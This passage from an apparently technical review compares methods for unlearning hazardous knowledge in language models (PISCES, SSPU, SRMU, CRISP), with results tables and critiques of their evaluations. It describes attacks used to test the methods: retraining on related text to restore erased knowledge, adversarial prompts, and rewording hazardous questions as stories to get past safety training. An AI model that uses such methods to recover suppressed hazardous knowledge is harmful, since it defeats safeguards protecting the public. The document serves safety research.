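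| Llama | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| Llama | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |

PISCES has the best average for both erasure and specificity in each model, but its lead varies widely between competing methods. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report a gain in specificity of up to 31%, which is roughly its lead over ELM on similar topics in Gemma. Its lead over RMU on similar topics is 7 points in Gemma and 1 point in Llama, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap in both models. The clearest advantage over RMU before relearning is on MMLU in Gemma, where PISCES keeps 97.2% of the original score and RMU keeps 92.3%. In Llama, the two methods are nearly tied on everything except relearning.

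The tests also involve an easier task than most safety work. Erasing Harry Potter requires removing a whole subject while keeping separate ones, such as *The Lord of the Rings*. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test PISCES on removing only part of a subject, as unlearning hazardous biology would require.

### What the edited models write

After the RMU edit, Gemma often calls a question a riddle or a clever play on words. After the PISCES edit, it tends to answer fluently but incorrectly. For example, when asked for the first name of Draco Malfoy's father, it answers "Lionel" instead of "Lucius". A developer who wanted the model to admit ignorance would need to train it further.

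In several of the published answers, Gemma also changes the question. It answers a question about the hole on a golf course by describing the pocket of a pool table. When asked about the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, it writes about "raw (unprocessed) cannibal". In its answer to a question about gambling, it changes "legal gambling" to "legal grabbing".

These are only a few selected examples, but they fit how PISCES selects features. It picks features that promote the word "cannabis", so the edit may block the word more thoroughly than the knowledge behind it. Suslik and colleagues, two of whom also worked on PISCES, give a similar reason for leaving it out of their main comparison, which uses multiple-choice questions. They say PISCES targets what a model writes in open-ended answers.

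### Relearning

For the relearning test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gathered Wikipedia articles about each concept and related ones, along with text written by GPT-4o. They removed sentences that closely resembled a test answer or from which a question-answering model could extract an answer. They read 5% of the remaining paragraphs and found no answers.

The PISCES percentages are not directly comparable with Deeb and Roger's recovery rates, because they are divided by the accuracy of the original model without retraining and so can exceed 100%. Facts about one concept are also less independent than the unconnected events Deeb and Roger used. An article about Hogwarts might help a model guess a fact that has been removed from it, which would inflate the scores of all five methods.

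The strongest evidence for PISCES comes from Llama, because PISCES and RMU have similar effects there before relearning. They leave 7.7% and 8.3% of the original accuracy on the erased concepts and do similar damage elsewhere. After relearning, those figures rise to 65.4% for PISCES and 93.2% for RMU, a difference well outside the confidence intervals. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report a maximum robustness gain over a rival of 38% in the preprint and 41% in the conference version.

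In Gemma, MEMIT scored 52.1% after relearning and PISCES scored 51.5%, but MEMIT's score may be low because the edit left the model bad at answering questions in general. The edited model kept only 38.0% of its accuracy on similar topics, 56.9% of its MMLU score and about half of its score for following instructions coherently. In Llama, where MEMIT did much less damage to general ability, relearning restored all of the lost accuracy. PISCES does not have this problem on average, since its models keep nearly all of their MMLU score.

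Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that editing the parameters that encode a concept removes it more thoroughly than general fine-tuning does. But the edits may also resist retraining because they are large. Fine-tuning usually changes weights by small amounts, so a short run may not reverse a coefficient that PISCES has set to $-20$ or $-250$, even if much of the knowledge remains elsewhere in the model. Longer retraining would help distinguish these explanations. Retraining on text without the answers still raised Llama's accuracy from 7.7% to 65.4% of its original level, so the erasure was far from complete.

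The researchers also tried to recover erased knowledge of five concepts through prompts alone, using an adversarial prompt and a string of tokens optimised to make the model answer. Neither attack had much effect on PISCES, ELM or RMU, so the researchers left prompt attacks out of the main evaluation.

### Clean features and failed erasures

The method can only remove what the SAE has isolated as a feature. To study this limit, Gur-Arieh and colleagues rated each feature they had used in Gemma as aligned if it represented the target concept itself, rather than something broader or different. The table gives the share of aligned features and the results for each concept, with the results again as percentages of the original scores.

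| Concept | Features | Aligned | Erased concept | Similar topics | MMLU | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Rome | 4 | 50 | 2.7 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 40.5 |
| Harry Potter | 5 | 100 | 4.5 | 78.5 | 97.3 | 31.8 |
| Pornography | 5 | 0 | 40.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | 53.3 |
| Republic of Ireland | 6 | 100 | 10.7 | 88.6 | 98.9 | 67.8 |
| Uranium | 7 | 0 | 36.8 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 42.1 |
| Culture of Greece | 8 | 100 | 27.2 | 88.3 | 101.2 | 68.1 |
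| Gambling | 8 | 100 | 10.0 | 88.8 | 92.0 | 26.6 |
| Golf | 9 | 100 | 3.8 | 85.3 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Baseball | 13 | 100 | 13.6 | 94.4 | 99.8 | 77.2 |
| Cannabis | 13 | 85 | 20.5 | 62.5 | 96.0 | 29.4 |
| Guns | 17 | 100 | 8.0 | 64.5 | 84.9 | 52.0 |

PISCES did poorly on uranium, the concept closest to weapons of mass destruction. The edited model kept 36.8% of its original accuracy on the subject. None of the seven features PISCES used was specific to uranium. One had "nuclear", "radioactive" and "isotope" among its top tokens, with "Uranium" further down.

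A uranium edit of the same model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had a similar outcome. According to its page, *gemma 2 2b it pisces uranium*, accuracy on test questions fell from 52% to 20%. The listed settings include 42 and 0.4, which appear to be $\mu$ and $\tau$. If so, the edit set coefficients to 42 times the maximum in the opposite direction, and the model still answered a fifth of the questions correctly.

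Across the 11 concepts, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a correlation of $-0.72$ between alignment and remaining accuracy, so concepts with better-aligned features tended to be erased more completely. This result depends on uranium and pornography, the only concepts with no aligned features. Across the other nine, the correlation is about $+0.26$. The data support the claim that PISCES struggles when no feature matches the concept, but not the claim that it works steadily better as the match improves.

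Alignment was also a poor predictor of how well an erasure would withstand relearning. All the features for golf and gambling were aligned. The edit cut accuracy on golf to 3.8%, but relearning brought it back to 76.9%, while accuracy on gambling recovered to just 26.6%.

The researchers found a second correlation, of $-0.64$, between the number of features edited and the MMLU score. They suggest that editing more features causes more reconstruction error. One concept, guns, accounts for most of this result too. Without it, the correlation is about $-0.17$.

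All 17 gun features received the highest rating, for clearly representing the concept, but the edit still had the worst MMLU score of any concept and cut accuracy on similar topics to 64.5%. Reconstruction error could be responsible, as the researchers propose. Alternatively, the neurons involved in guns may also fire on texts about war or policing, where they would now write a large negative gun component. Rebuilding the same vectors without changing any features would show how much damage comes from reconstruction alone.

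### What an edit costs

Once the SAEs exist, PISCES takes little compute. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that erasing one concept takes $5 \times 10^{14}$ arithmetic operations in Gemma and $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ in Llama. RMU needs about six times as many in Gemma and ten times as many in Llama. MEMIT needs about as many as PISCES in Gemma.

PISCES's computational advantage over RMU grows with the number of concepts to unlearn. Most of the computation in PISCES goes into projecting all the SAE features onto the vocabulary, which has to be done only once. Unlearning ten concepts therefore takes almost the same amount of computation as unlearning one, while RMU needs ten times as much.

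These estimates cover only the edits. They exclude the search through 100 configurations, which every method needed, and the training of the SAEs, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge adds significantly to the total. The researchers could use public SAEs for Gemma and Llama, but developers with a new model would first have to train one for each MLP layer they wanted to edit.

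## Steering fine-tuning with feature subspaces: SSPU, May 2025, and feature-selective misdirection

Unlike PISCES, SSPU (SAE-Guided Subspace Projection Unlearning) needs only one SAE, because it changes the weights by fine-tuning, guided by the SAE's features. It modifies RMU in two ways. SAE features determine where training pushes the activations on forget texts, and a penalty discourages weight changes unrelated to the forget topic. According to *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, SSPU removes more hazardous knowledge than RMU and reduces general ability by a similar amount. However, the advantage is small on the main test, and the experiments do not show that the features produce it.

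### Choosing two sets of features

For Gemma-2-2B-it, the researchers used a public SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on the residual stream at layer 3. They chose this layer by suppressing features at six of the model's 26 layers and checking where accuracy on hazardous questions fell most. They did not check general ability at this stage, so they could have picked a layer where the intervention does more damage overall.

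SSPU scores each feature by its squared activation. If feature $j$ has the value $z_{i,t,j}$ on token $t$ of text $i$, its forget score is

$$F_j = \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{i=1}^{N_f}\sum_{t} z_{i,t,j}^2 ,$$

where $N_f$ is the number of forget texts. The retain score $R_j$ is the same quantity for the retain texts. Because of the squaring, one token with a value of 10 counts as much as 100 tokens with a value of 1.

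To find features relevant to the forget topic, SSPU computes the ratio $F_j / \max(R_j, \varepsilon)$, where the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Of the features whose ratio exceeds a chosen percentile, it selects the $K$ with the highest forget scores. The "irrelevant" features are the $K$ with the lowest forget scores in the whole dictionary. In the main Gemma experiment, $K$ was 1,024.

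For cybersecurity, the highest-scoring feature responds to terms about cyber threats. Others in the top twenty respond to encryption, packet headers, national security and technology in general. The relevant set therefore covers much of ordinary computing as well as attacks on computers, and it must become broader by the thousandth feature. The irrelevant set includes features for profits, church organisations and the name "Jones".

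### From features to a training loss

SSPU uses QR decomposition to turn the decoder directions of each set into a basis. This procedure takes the directions one at a time, removes the part of each that lies along the earlier ones, and scales the remainder to length 1. For example, it turns $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ into $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. This gives two matrices with perpendicular columns, $U_{\mathrm{rel}}$ for the relevant features and $U_{\mathrm{irr}}$ for the irrelevant ones. For either matrix $U$, multiplying a vector by $UU^\top$ gives the part of the vector that lies in the subspace spanned by the columns of $U$.

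Instead of using a random vector $r$ directly as the target, as RMU does, SSPU first projects it into the irrelevant subspace and then scales it to length $\gamma$:

$$c = \gamma\,\frac{U_{\mathrm{irr}}U_{\mathrm{irr}}^\top r}{\|U_{\mathrm{irr}}U_{\mathrm{irr}}^\top r\|_2} .$$

For a forget text $x_f$ and a retain text $x_r$, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h_\theta(x_f) - c\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|h_\theta(x_r) - h_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_r)\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{W} \big\|(I - U_{\mathrm{rel}}U_{\mathrm{rel}}^\top)(W - W_0)\big\|_2^2 .$$

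The first two terms are the same as in RMU, but with a new target. The third term sums, over all trainable matrices $W$, the part of the change from the original weights $W_0$ that lies outside the relevant subspace. The listed settings are $\gamma = 200$, $\alpha = 50$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$.

Training changes only the up-projection matrices in the MLPs of layers 1 to 3. These matrices take their input from the residual stream, so the projection in the third term has to act on their input side. If the penalty were a hard constraint, the change to each matrix would not affect inputs with no component in the relevant subspace. The edited layers could then process text unrelated to security as before, while the change would move the activations of security text towards the irrelevant directions.

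In practice, the protection is weaker. The penalty only discourages changes outside the subspace, and the activations of harmless text about encryption or networks lie partly inside it. The SAE's directions also describe the stream at layer 3, but the edited matrices read normalised versions of the stream at earlier points, where those directions may fit less well.

### Results on cybersecurity questions

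The researchers used the cybersecurity part of WMDP as the forget topic and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. Besides MMLU, they measured performance on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and GSM8K, which contains school math problems. All scores below are percentages.

| Model | Method | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
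| Gemma | Original | 37.59 | 56.83 | 49.20 | 43.75 |
| Gemma | RMU | 27.13 | 56.00 | 47.12 | 39.80 |
| Gemma | Clamping | 29.94 | 35.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma | SSPU | 23.91 | 55.55 | 48.47 | 42.08 |
| Llama | Original | 46.00 | 68.03 | 62.55 | 77.33 |
| Llama | RMU | 26.17 | 26.68 | 28.27 | 1.21 |
| Llama | Clamping | 34.64 | 31.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama | SSPU | 26.12 | 62.42 | 63.39 | 23.35 |

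In Gemma, SSPU's hazardous score is 3.22 points below RMU's, but both are close to the 25% expected from guessing. Of the 1,987 questions in WMDP-Cyber, the RMU model answered 539 correctly and the SSPU model 475. Guessing would give about 497, with a standard deviation of 19. A score below 25% does not mean that a model has forgotten more than one at 25%, so at most 2.1 points of SSPU's lead can reflect additional forgetting. All the runs used a single random seed, so it is unknown how much the gap would vary between runs.

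The paper reports that SSPU improves average utility by 2.88% over RMU, but the table shows a smaller gain. The three utility scores average 47.64 for RMU and 48.70 for SSPU, a difference of 1.06 points, or 2.2% in relative terms. In a further experiment on hazardous biology, SSPU lowered the score from 64.96% to 26.16%, and RMU lowered it to 29.46%. SSPU's average utility in that experiment was 0.4 points lower than RMU's, and its MMLU score was 50.61%, compared with 52.29% for RMU.

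The difference is much larger in Llama. SSPU and RMU reduce the hazardous score equally, but RMU lowers the model's MMLU score to near chance, while SSPU preserves most of the model's general knowledge. However, SSPU still reduces its mathematics score from 77.33% to 23.35%.

RMU's collapse in Llama may be due to poor tuning. The SSPU paper lists only one set of RMU settings, with a retain weight $\alpha$ of 50. Li and colleagues tuned RMU separately for three models and chose weights of 350, 1,200 and 1,600. These weights are not strictly comparable, since the best value also depends on the layer and the length of the target vector. But RMU does not generally ruin models of this size, as the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B shows.

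### Clamping and reworded questions

The clamping baseline looks too weak to be an informative comparison. It used only the cyber-threat feature, clamped at $-200$ in Gemma, ten times the magnitude of the clamp that changed the answer in Farrell and colleagues' example. Scores of exactly zero on TruthfulQA and GSM8K suggest that the model no longer gave usable answers. In the preprint of *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, a strength of $-500$ lowered MMLU to 25.07%, the level of guessing.

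It is also unclear what this baseline did, because the paper's two versions describe it differently. The preprint describes adding a negative multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream, whether or not the feature is active. The conference version describes clamping the feature only where it is active, yet reports the same scores at $-200$. An unconditional shift would affect harmless text too, which could explain the collapse. Clamping did far less damage in Muhamed and colleagues' tests, so the table does not show that SSPU is better than clamping done well.

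The researchers then reworded the hazardous questions in four ways that often get past a chat model's safety training, such as setting them in a story. SSPU stayed at or below 25% on all four versions, while the clamped model scored between 33% and 42%. RMU scored 2.83 points higher than SSPU. In these tests, simple rewording did not bring the answers back after SSPU, but the knowledge may still be in the weights, and the paper has no relearning test.

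### Does RMU's random target waste effort?

RMU's random target vector points partly along the relevant directions and partly along the irrelevant ones. According to the SSPU paper, RMU's training steps therefore include "spurious components" that do not consistently move activations away from the topic, which weakens the forgetting. SSPU tries to fix this by projecting the target into the irrelevant subspace.

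A different account of RMU suggests that the target's direction matters little. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split its forget loss into two parts. For activations $z_1, \dots, z_m$ with the average $\bar z$,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \|z_j - cu\|_2^2 = \|\bar z - cu\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \|z_j - \bar z\|_2^2 .$$

Here $cu$ is RMU's target. Reducing the first part moves the average activation to the target, and reducing the second draws all the activations together. Suppose the model has learned that someone's father was a florist and their mother a game developer. If the activations for the two parents reach the same point, later layers receive the same input for both and must produce the same answer.

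The target does not appear in the second part, so this loss of information does not depend on the target's direction. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small RMU loss leaves little statistical dependence between the activations and the next token, for any target direction. Their proof concerns the model's final layer, but RMU and SSPU train activations at an earlier one. Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, also explain RMU without assigning a meaning to the direction. They show theoretically that pushing activations to a random target makes the model less confident about which token to produce.

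SSPU's own target may also point partly along the relevant directions. SSPU builds the relevant and irrelevant bases separately, and QR decomposition only makes the directions within each basis perpendicular to one another. The two subspaces therefore need not be orthogonal, although the paper describes the irrelevant subspace as orthogonal to all the forget-relevant directions. A feature can be inactive on every security text and still have a decoder direction close to that of a security feature.

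The overlap could be large. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a randomly oriented unit vector has an expected share of $k/d$ of its squared length in any given subspace of $k$ dimensions. Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. If the two 1,024-dimensional subspaces were random, a target in the irrelevant one would on average have

$$\frac{1024}{2304} \approx 44\%$$

of its squared length in the relevant one. For a target of length 200, that is a component of about 133 in the subspace it is supposed to avoid.

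RMU's unprojected target would have the same expected share, 44%, so projecting into a random subspace would bring no benefit on average. Trained features are not random, so their actual overlap could be smaller or larger, but the paper does not report it. A simple fix would be to subtract $U_{\mathrm{rel}}U_{\mathrm{rel}}^\top r$ from the random vector $r$, which leaves a target perpendicular to the relevant subspace.

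The experiments with different subspace sizes also fit the argument poorly. With $K = 50$, only about 2% of a random target's squared length would lie in the relevant subspace, so little of RMU's steering could be wasted there. Yet SSPU with $K = 50$ already lowered Gemma's hazardous score to 25.47%, about half of the drop from RMU's 27.13% to the 23.70% SSPU reached with $K = 1{,}000$. Something other than avoiding the relevant directions may account for that part of the gain, although differences this small could also be noise.

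The published SSPU algorithm draws a new random vector for every batch, while the original RMU keeps the same one throughout training. SSPU's vectors point in all directions equally often, so its targets average to zero. Over many batches, the net effect is to pull activations towards zero, with or without the projection.

### What the weight penalty does

The researchers varied the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, with $K$ fixed at 100. The first row shows SSPU with no penalty at all.

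| $\lambda$ | Gemma, WMDP-Cyber | Gemma, MMLU | Llama, WMDP-Cyber | Llama, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.96 | 54.84 | 23.16 | 24.15 |
| 0.0001 | 24.96 | 55.76 | 23.86 | 47.16 |
| 0.001 | 24.96 | 55.76 | 29.34 | 63.62 |
| 0.01 | 25.11 | 55.83 | 41.37 | 65.42 |

In Gemma, the penalty makes almost no difference to forgetting and adds about one point on MMLU. In Llama, it prevents severe damage to the model. Without it, SSPU does as much damage as RMU does in the main comparison, even though the target is in the irrelevant subspace. SSPU's large advantage over RMU in Llama therefore comes from the penalty rather than the projected target.

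The benefit may have little to do with features. With $K = 100$, the relevant subspace has at most 100 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, and the penalty applies to all the others, so it is almost the same as penalising any change to the weights, a standard way to stop fine-tuning from damaging a model. The results in Llama fit this explanation. A stronger penalty preserves more general knowledge but also more hazardous knowledge, and at $\lambda = 0.01$ the model keeps most of the hazardous knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

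Increasing $K$ has a similar effect to weakening the penalty because it leaves more directions free. As $K$ rose from 50 to 1,000 in Llama, the hazardous score fell from 31.96% to 26.02% and MMLU fell from 65.66% to 56.56%. The researchers would have needed to compare SSPU with RMU plus an ordinary penalty on all weight changes to find out whether the SAE contributes anything here.

### Harmless security knowledge

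SSPU is meant to be precise, but its evaluation does not measure the knowledge most at risk. The retain set is general Wikipedia text, and the paper reports only overall MMLU scores. If a model lost all its knowledge of legitimate computer security, its score on that subject might fall from, say, 70% to 25%. The overall score would then fall by only 0.8 points if each of MMLU's 57 subjects counted equally. SSPU lowered Gemma's overall score by 1.28 points, a drop large enough to include such a loss.

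RMU can damage knowledge related to what it removes. When Li and colleagues used it to remove two law subjects from Zephyr-7B, accuracy on jurisprudence, a related subject they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. The overall MMLU score fell only from 58.6% to 54.5%. SSPU could have the same problem, especially since its relevant features include ones for encryption and a public catalogue of software weaknesses, which both matter to defenders.

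### Selecting coordinates without a dictionary

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, December 2025) presents SRMU (Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which also modifies RMU's target but uses no SAE. It therefore tests whether selective misdirection needs SAE features. SRMU's "features" are the individual coordinates of an activation vector. A coordinate, like a neuron, usually helps represent many unrelated things.

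SRMU averages the activations at the chosen layer over forget texts and over retain texts. If the averages for one coordinate are $v_f$ and $v_r$, the version that worked best gives it the importance

$$I = \log\!\left(1 + \frac{v_f}{v_r + \varepsilon}\right) ,$$

and then divides all the importances by the largest one. Each coordinate also gets a random sign, $V = \pm 1$. The target for that coordinate is $c\,V I$, where $c$ sets the overall strength.

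Suppose one coordinate averages 3 on forget texts and 1 on retain texts, and another averages 1 on forget texts and 3 on retain texts. Their importances are $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ and $\log \tfrac{4}{3} \approx 0.29$. If the first importance is the largest of any coordinate, the final weights are 1 and 0.21. With $c = 10$, training pushes the first coordinate towards $10$ or $-10$ and the second towards $2.1$ or $-2.1$.

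The rest of the loss is the same as RMU's, which makes SRMU less selective than its name suggests. Coordinates with no importance have a target of zero instead of their original values, so training on forget texts also pushes these supposedly irrelevant coordinates toward zero. This may do little harm, since MMLU and the hazardous scores hardly changed when Chen and colleagues set the whole target to zero. But that result makes it unclear why SSPU unlearns, because its changing targets average to zero. Either its code keeps the target fixed or the variation between batches has an effect of its own.

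### How SRMU compares with RMU

Chen and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B with two kinds of retain set, Wikipedia text and harmless text from the same field as the forget set. They call the second condition "high entanglement" because the forget and retain texts share much of their vocabulary. Their comparison includes Adaptive RMU, from Dang and colleagues, which adjusts the target vector's length to the size of the activations.

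| Retain set | Method | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 64.7 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| Wikipedia | RMU | 28.8 | 28.0 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia | Adaptive RMU | 25.3 | 26.7 | 55.0 |
| Wikipedia | SRMU | 28.5 | 25.8 | 57.1 |
| Same field | RMU | 48.5 | 41.1 | 51.9 |
| Same field | Adaptive RMU | 49.3 | 37.7 | 51.2 |
| Same field | SRMU | 38.3 | 37.1 | 52.5 |

With Wikipedia as the retain set, SRMU does slightly better than RMU on every measure. The clearest gain is 2.2 points on cybersecurity, but the scores are again close to guessing. With retain texts from the same field, SRMU leads by about 10 points on biology, where the scores are well above the 25% expected from guessing. On cybersecurity it is only 0.6 points ahead of Adaptive RMU, and all three methods leave much of the hazardous knowledge in place.

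This condition is hard for RMU partly because the two halves of its loss conflict. One moves activations on technical text towards the target, while the other holds activations on very similar text in place. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) instead varied how much a model's own representations overlap, by training six small models that separated biology from other subjects to different degrees. RMU and two other methods achieved better trade-offs in the models with cleaner separation, which supports the idea that shared representations cause some of the damage.

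Chen and colleagues attribute SRMU's gains to its choice of coordinates, but two of their experiments make this less certain. Removing the importance weights lowered MMLU from 57.1% to 51.7%, but also lowered the average hazardous score from 27.2% to 25.0%. Since the weights never exceed 1, removing them lengthens the target if $c$ stays the same. Both drops may therefore come from stronger steering, which causes more forgetting and more damage, rather than from a loss of selectivity.

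The other experiment changed the importance formula. The ratio formula was best overall, but one alternative was competitive over part of the range. That alternative gave the highest weights to coordinates active on both forget and retain texts, which is roughly the opposite of selecting what is specific to the forget set. Chen and colleagues used Wikipedia as the retain set in both experiments, so neither explains the large gain on biology in the harder condition.

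SRMU's evaluation has the same gap as SSPU's. Chen and colleagues trained on harmless biology and cybersecurity texts but reported only overall MMLU, so the results do not show whether the model kept its knowledge of virology or defensive security.

On cybersecurity with Wikipedia as the retain set, SRMU outperformed RMU by 2.2 points in Zephyr, and SSPU outperformed it by 3.2 points in Gemma. The models and training settings differ, so these figures do not show which method is better, but SRMU's result shows that a small improvement over RMU is possible without a dictionary. Running SSPU with random subspaces of the same size would make it clearer whether its dictionary adds anything. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later applied this control to a related method.

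## Training a model until its features fall silent: CRISP, August 2025

Like SSPU, CRISP changes the weights by fine-tuning. SSPU pushes activations towards a target vector, whereas CRISP's loss measures how active the chosen SAE features are, so training succeeds when hazardous text stops activating them. Ashuach and colleagues released CRISP as a preprint in August 2025 and presented it at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, in July 2026. In their biology tests, CRISP removed about as much hazardous knowledge as a well-tuned RMU and kept more ordinary biology. Its advantage on cybersecurity was smaller, and the researchers did not test whether retraining brings the knowledge back.

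### Choosing the features

CRISP starts by running the forget set and the retain set through the model and recording the value $a_i^{(t)}$ of each feature $i$ on each token $t$. It then counts the tokens on which a feature is active in each set and takes the difference:

$$\Delta\phi_i = \#\{t \in D_f : a_i^{(t)} > 0\} - \#\{t \in D_r : a_i^{(t)} > 0\} .$$

The $k$ features with the largest differences form a shortlist. For each of these, CRISP compares the total activity in the two sets,

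$$\rho_i = \frac{\sum_{t \in D_f} a_i^{(t)}}{\sum_{t \in D_r} a_i^{(t)} + \varepsilon} ,$$

and keeps the feature if $\rho_i$ is at least 3.

Suppose a comma feature is active on 900,000 forget tokens and 800,000 retain tokens, a virus feature on 50,000 and 5,000, and a feature for one rare virus on 300 and none. With $k = 2$, CRISP shortlists the comma and virus features, which have the largest differences (100,000 and 45,000). If each feature has the same value wherever it is active, their ratios are about 1.1 and 10, so CRISP drops the comma feature and keeps the virus feature. The rare-virus feature is the most specific of the three, but its difference of 300 is too small to make the shortlist, so CRISP never tests its ratio.

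The rule therefore favours features that are common in the forget set. CRISP can end up with fewer than $k$ features, unlike SSPU, which applies its ratio filter before filling its quota. CRISP repeats the selection at every layer where it uses an SAE. For biology in Llama, the best configuration used 13 layers and $k = 10$, which allows at most 130 features.

### Three losses

The first loss lowers the activity of the selected features $S$ on the forget set:

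$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{unlearn}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in D_f}\,\mathbb{E}_{i \in S}\left[a_i^{(t)} + \lambda c_t\right] .$$

Ashuach and colleagues define $c_t$ as the average activation of all features on token $t$. In the best configurations, $\lambda$ is between 20 and 40. As written, this second term makes the loss less selective, because it also penalises harmless features that activate on forget texts.

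The penalty on each harmless feature is small. The feature numbers in the paper suggest that Llama's SAEs have about 33,000 features each. With $\lambda = 40$ and ten selected features, each selected feature has a weight of about 0.1 in the loss, and each other feature about $40/33{,}000 \approx 0.0012$. But many other features may be active on the same token, and the paper has no experiment without this penalty.

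The second loss is RMU's retain term, averaged over several layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in D_r}\left\| h^{(t)} - h_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(t)} \right\|_2^2 .$$

It applies to the whole activation, including whatever the SAE fails to capture.

The third loss, for coherence, has the same form but applies only to the model's final layer. It uses 20 short explanations of basic topics in the field, written by Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4. For biology, these cover subjects such as how vaccines work and how the immune system responds to infection. The loss is meant to keep the model fluent on harmless topics close to the forget set.

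The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{unlearn}} + 0.99\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{coherence}} .$$

Training minimises this loss with LoRA adapters of rank 4 or 8 in layers 3 to 9. The SAEs read the residual stream at every second layer from layer 4 up to layer 14 in Gemma, and up to layer 18 or 28 in Llama. Layers 10 onwards keep their original weights, so training can turn off a feature at layer 28 only by changing what the earlier layers pass on. If some of the hazardous knowledge is stored in the MLP vectors of those later layers, CRISP can only stop the model from retrieving it.

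The unlearning loss also pushes feature activations only toward zero, and zeroing a feature had no noticeable effect in Farrell and colleagues' example. CRISP may succeed because it suppresses many features at several layers, or because its weight changes have effects beyond those features.

### Suppression that depends on context

Ashuach and colleagues call their method "context-sensitive", meaning that the model learns to keep the selected features inactive on texts like those in the forget set without changing its activations on texts like those in the retain set.

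One feature selected in Llama promotes the word "host". Directional ablation would suppress it in every text, whether about viruses, web servers or dinner parties. Suslik and colleagues ablate more narrowly, removing a concept's directions only from the MLP neurons most involved with it, but their edit still applies whenever one of those neurons fires, whatever the text is about. CRISP can in principle leave the "host" feature available in harmless contexts, because the early layers can learn to respond differently to different texts.

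How well the model learns this distinction depends on the training examples. If web servers and dinner parties appear in neither the retain set nor the coherence texts, no loss directly preserves how the model handles them. The selection rule makes the distinction harder to learn, because it picks features that are at least three times as active in the forget set as in the retain set. The retain set therefore has relatively few examples of these features in harmless use, which are the examples most useful for learning it.

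### How the researchers compared the methods

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For biology, the forget set was 5,000 texts on expert-level virology and the retain set was 5,000 on general biology. For cybersecurity, each set had 986 passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. Li and colleagues had gathered these passages for WMDP by searching for phrases such as "firewall bypass" for the forget set and "data structures" for the retain set. Ashuach and colleagues cut every text to 1,000 characters.

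The CRISP paper used half of the WMDP questions to choose settings and the other half for the final test. It measured harmless knowledge in the same field with MMLU's high school and college exams in biology or computer science, split the same way.

The CRISP paper compares its method with RMU and with ELM, the LoRA method from *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024). ELM trains the model to shift its predictions on the unwanted topic towards those it would make for a harmless alternative.

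The researchers tested 200 configurations of each method and chose the best by combining forgetting, accuracy on the harmless exams and a short version of MMLU. This search makes RMU a much stronger baseline than it was in the SSPU experiments, where it badly damaged Llama. Here, RMU left Llama's MMLU score unchanged after unlearning cybersecurity, although it also removed less of the hazardous knowledge.

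### Results on biology and cybersecurity

In the table below, "Hazardous" is accuracy on WMDP and "Same field" is accuracy on the harmless exams, both in per cent. "Fluency" and "Concept" are ratings from 0 to 2 of the model's writing about the field.

| Topic and model | Method | Hazardous | Same field | MMLU | Fluency | Concept | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Llama | Original | 68.29 | 76.81 | 61.15 | 1.24 | 1.77 | 56.60 |
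| | ELM | 41.44 | 62.17 | 55.31 | 0.25 | 1.24 | 33.93 |
| | RMU | 34.54 | 67.75 | 59.50 | 0.56 | 1.58 | 52.51 |
| | CRISP | 30.93 | 74.13 | 60.28 | 0.77 | 1.58 | 60.10 |
| Biology, Gemma | Original | 55.26 | 55.27 | 46.30 | 1.07 | 1.78 | 54.37 |
| | ELM | 27.80 | 40.54 | 35.80 | 0.14 | 1.20 | 22.13 |
| | RMU | 27.79 | 48.77 | 42.77 | 0.76 | 1.63 | 51.91 |
| | CRISP | 29.67 | 54.45 | 46.33 | 0.92 | 1.63 | 56.70 |
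| Cybersecurity, Llama | Original | 40.95 | 54.00 | 61.15 | 1.27 | 1.43 | 61.32 |
| | ELM | 30.78 | 53.00 | 58.56 | 0.99 | 1.40 | 58.91 |
| | RMU | 33.70 | 55.00 | 61.15 | 0.68 | 1.23 | 52.47 |
| | CRISP | 29.38 | 53.00 | 58.86 | 1.14 | 1.49 | 61.74 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma | Original | 33.90 | 39.00 | 46.30 | 1.05 | 1.46 | 52.57 |
| | ELM | 28.87 | 29.00 | 38.71 | 0.76 | 1.36 | 43.33 |
| | RMU | 28.67 | 36.00 | 44.79 | 0.64 | 1.23 | 44.79 |
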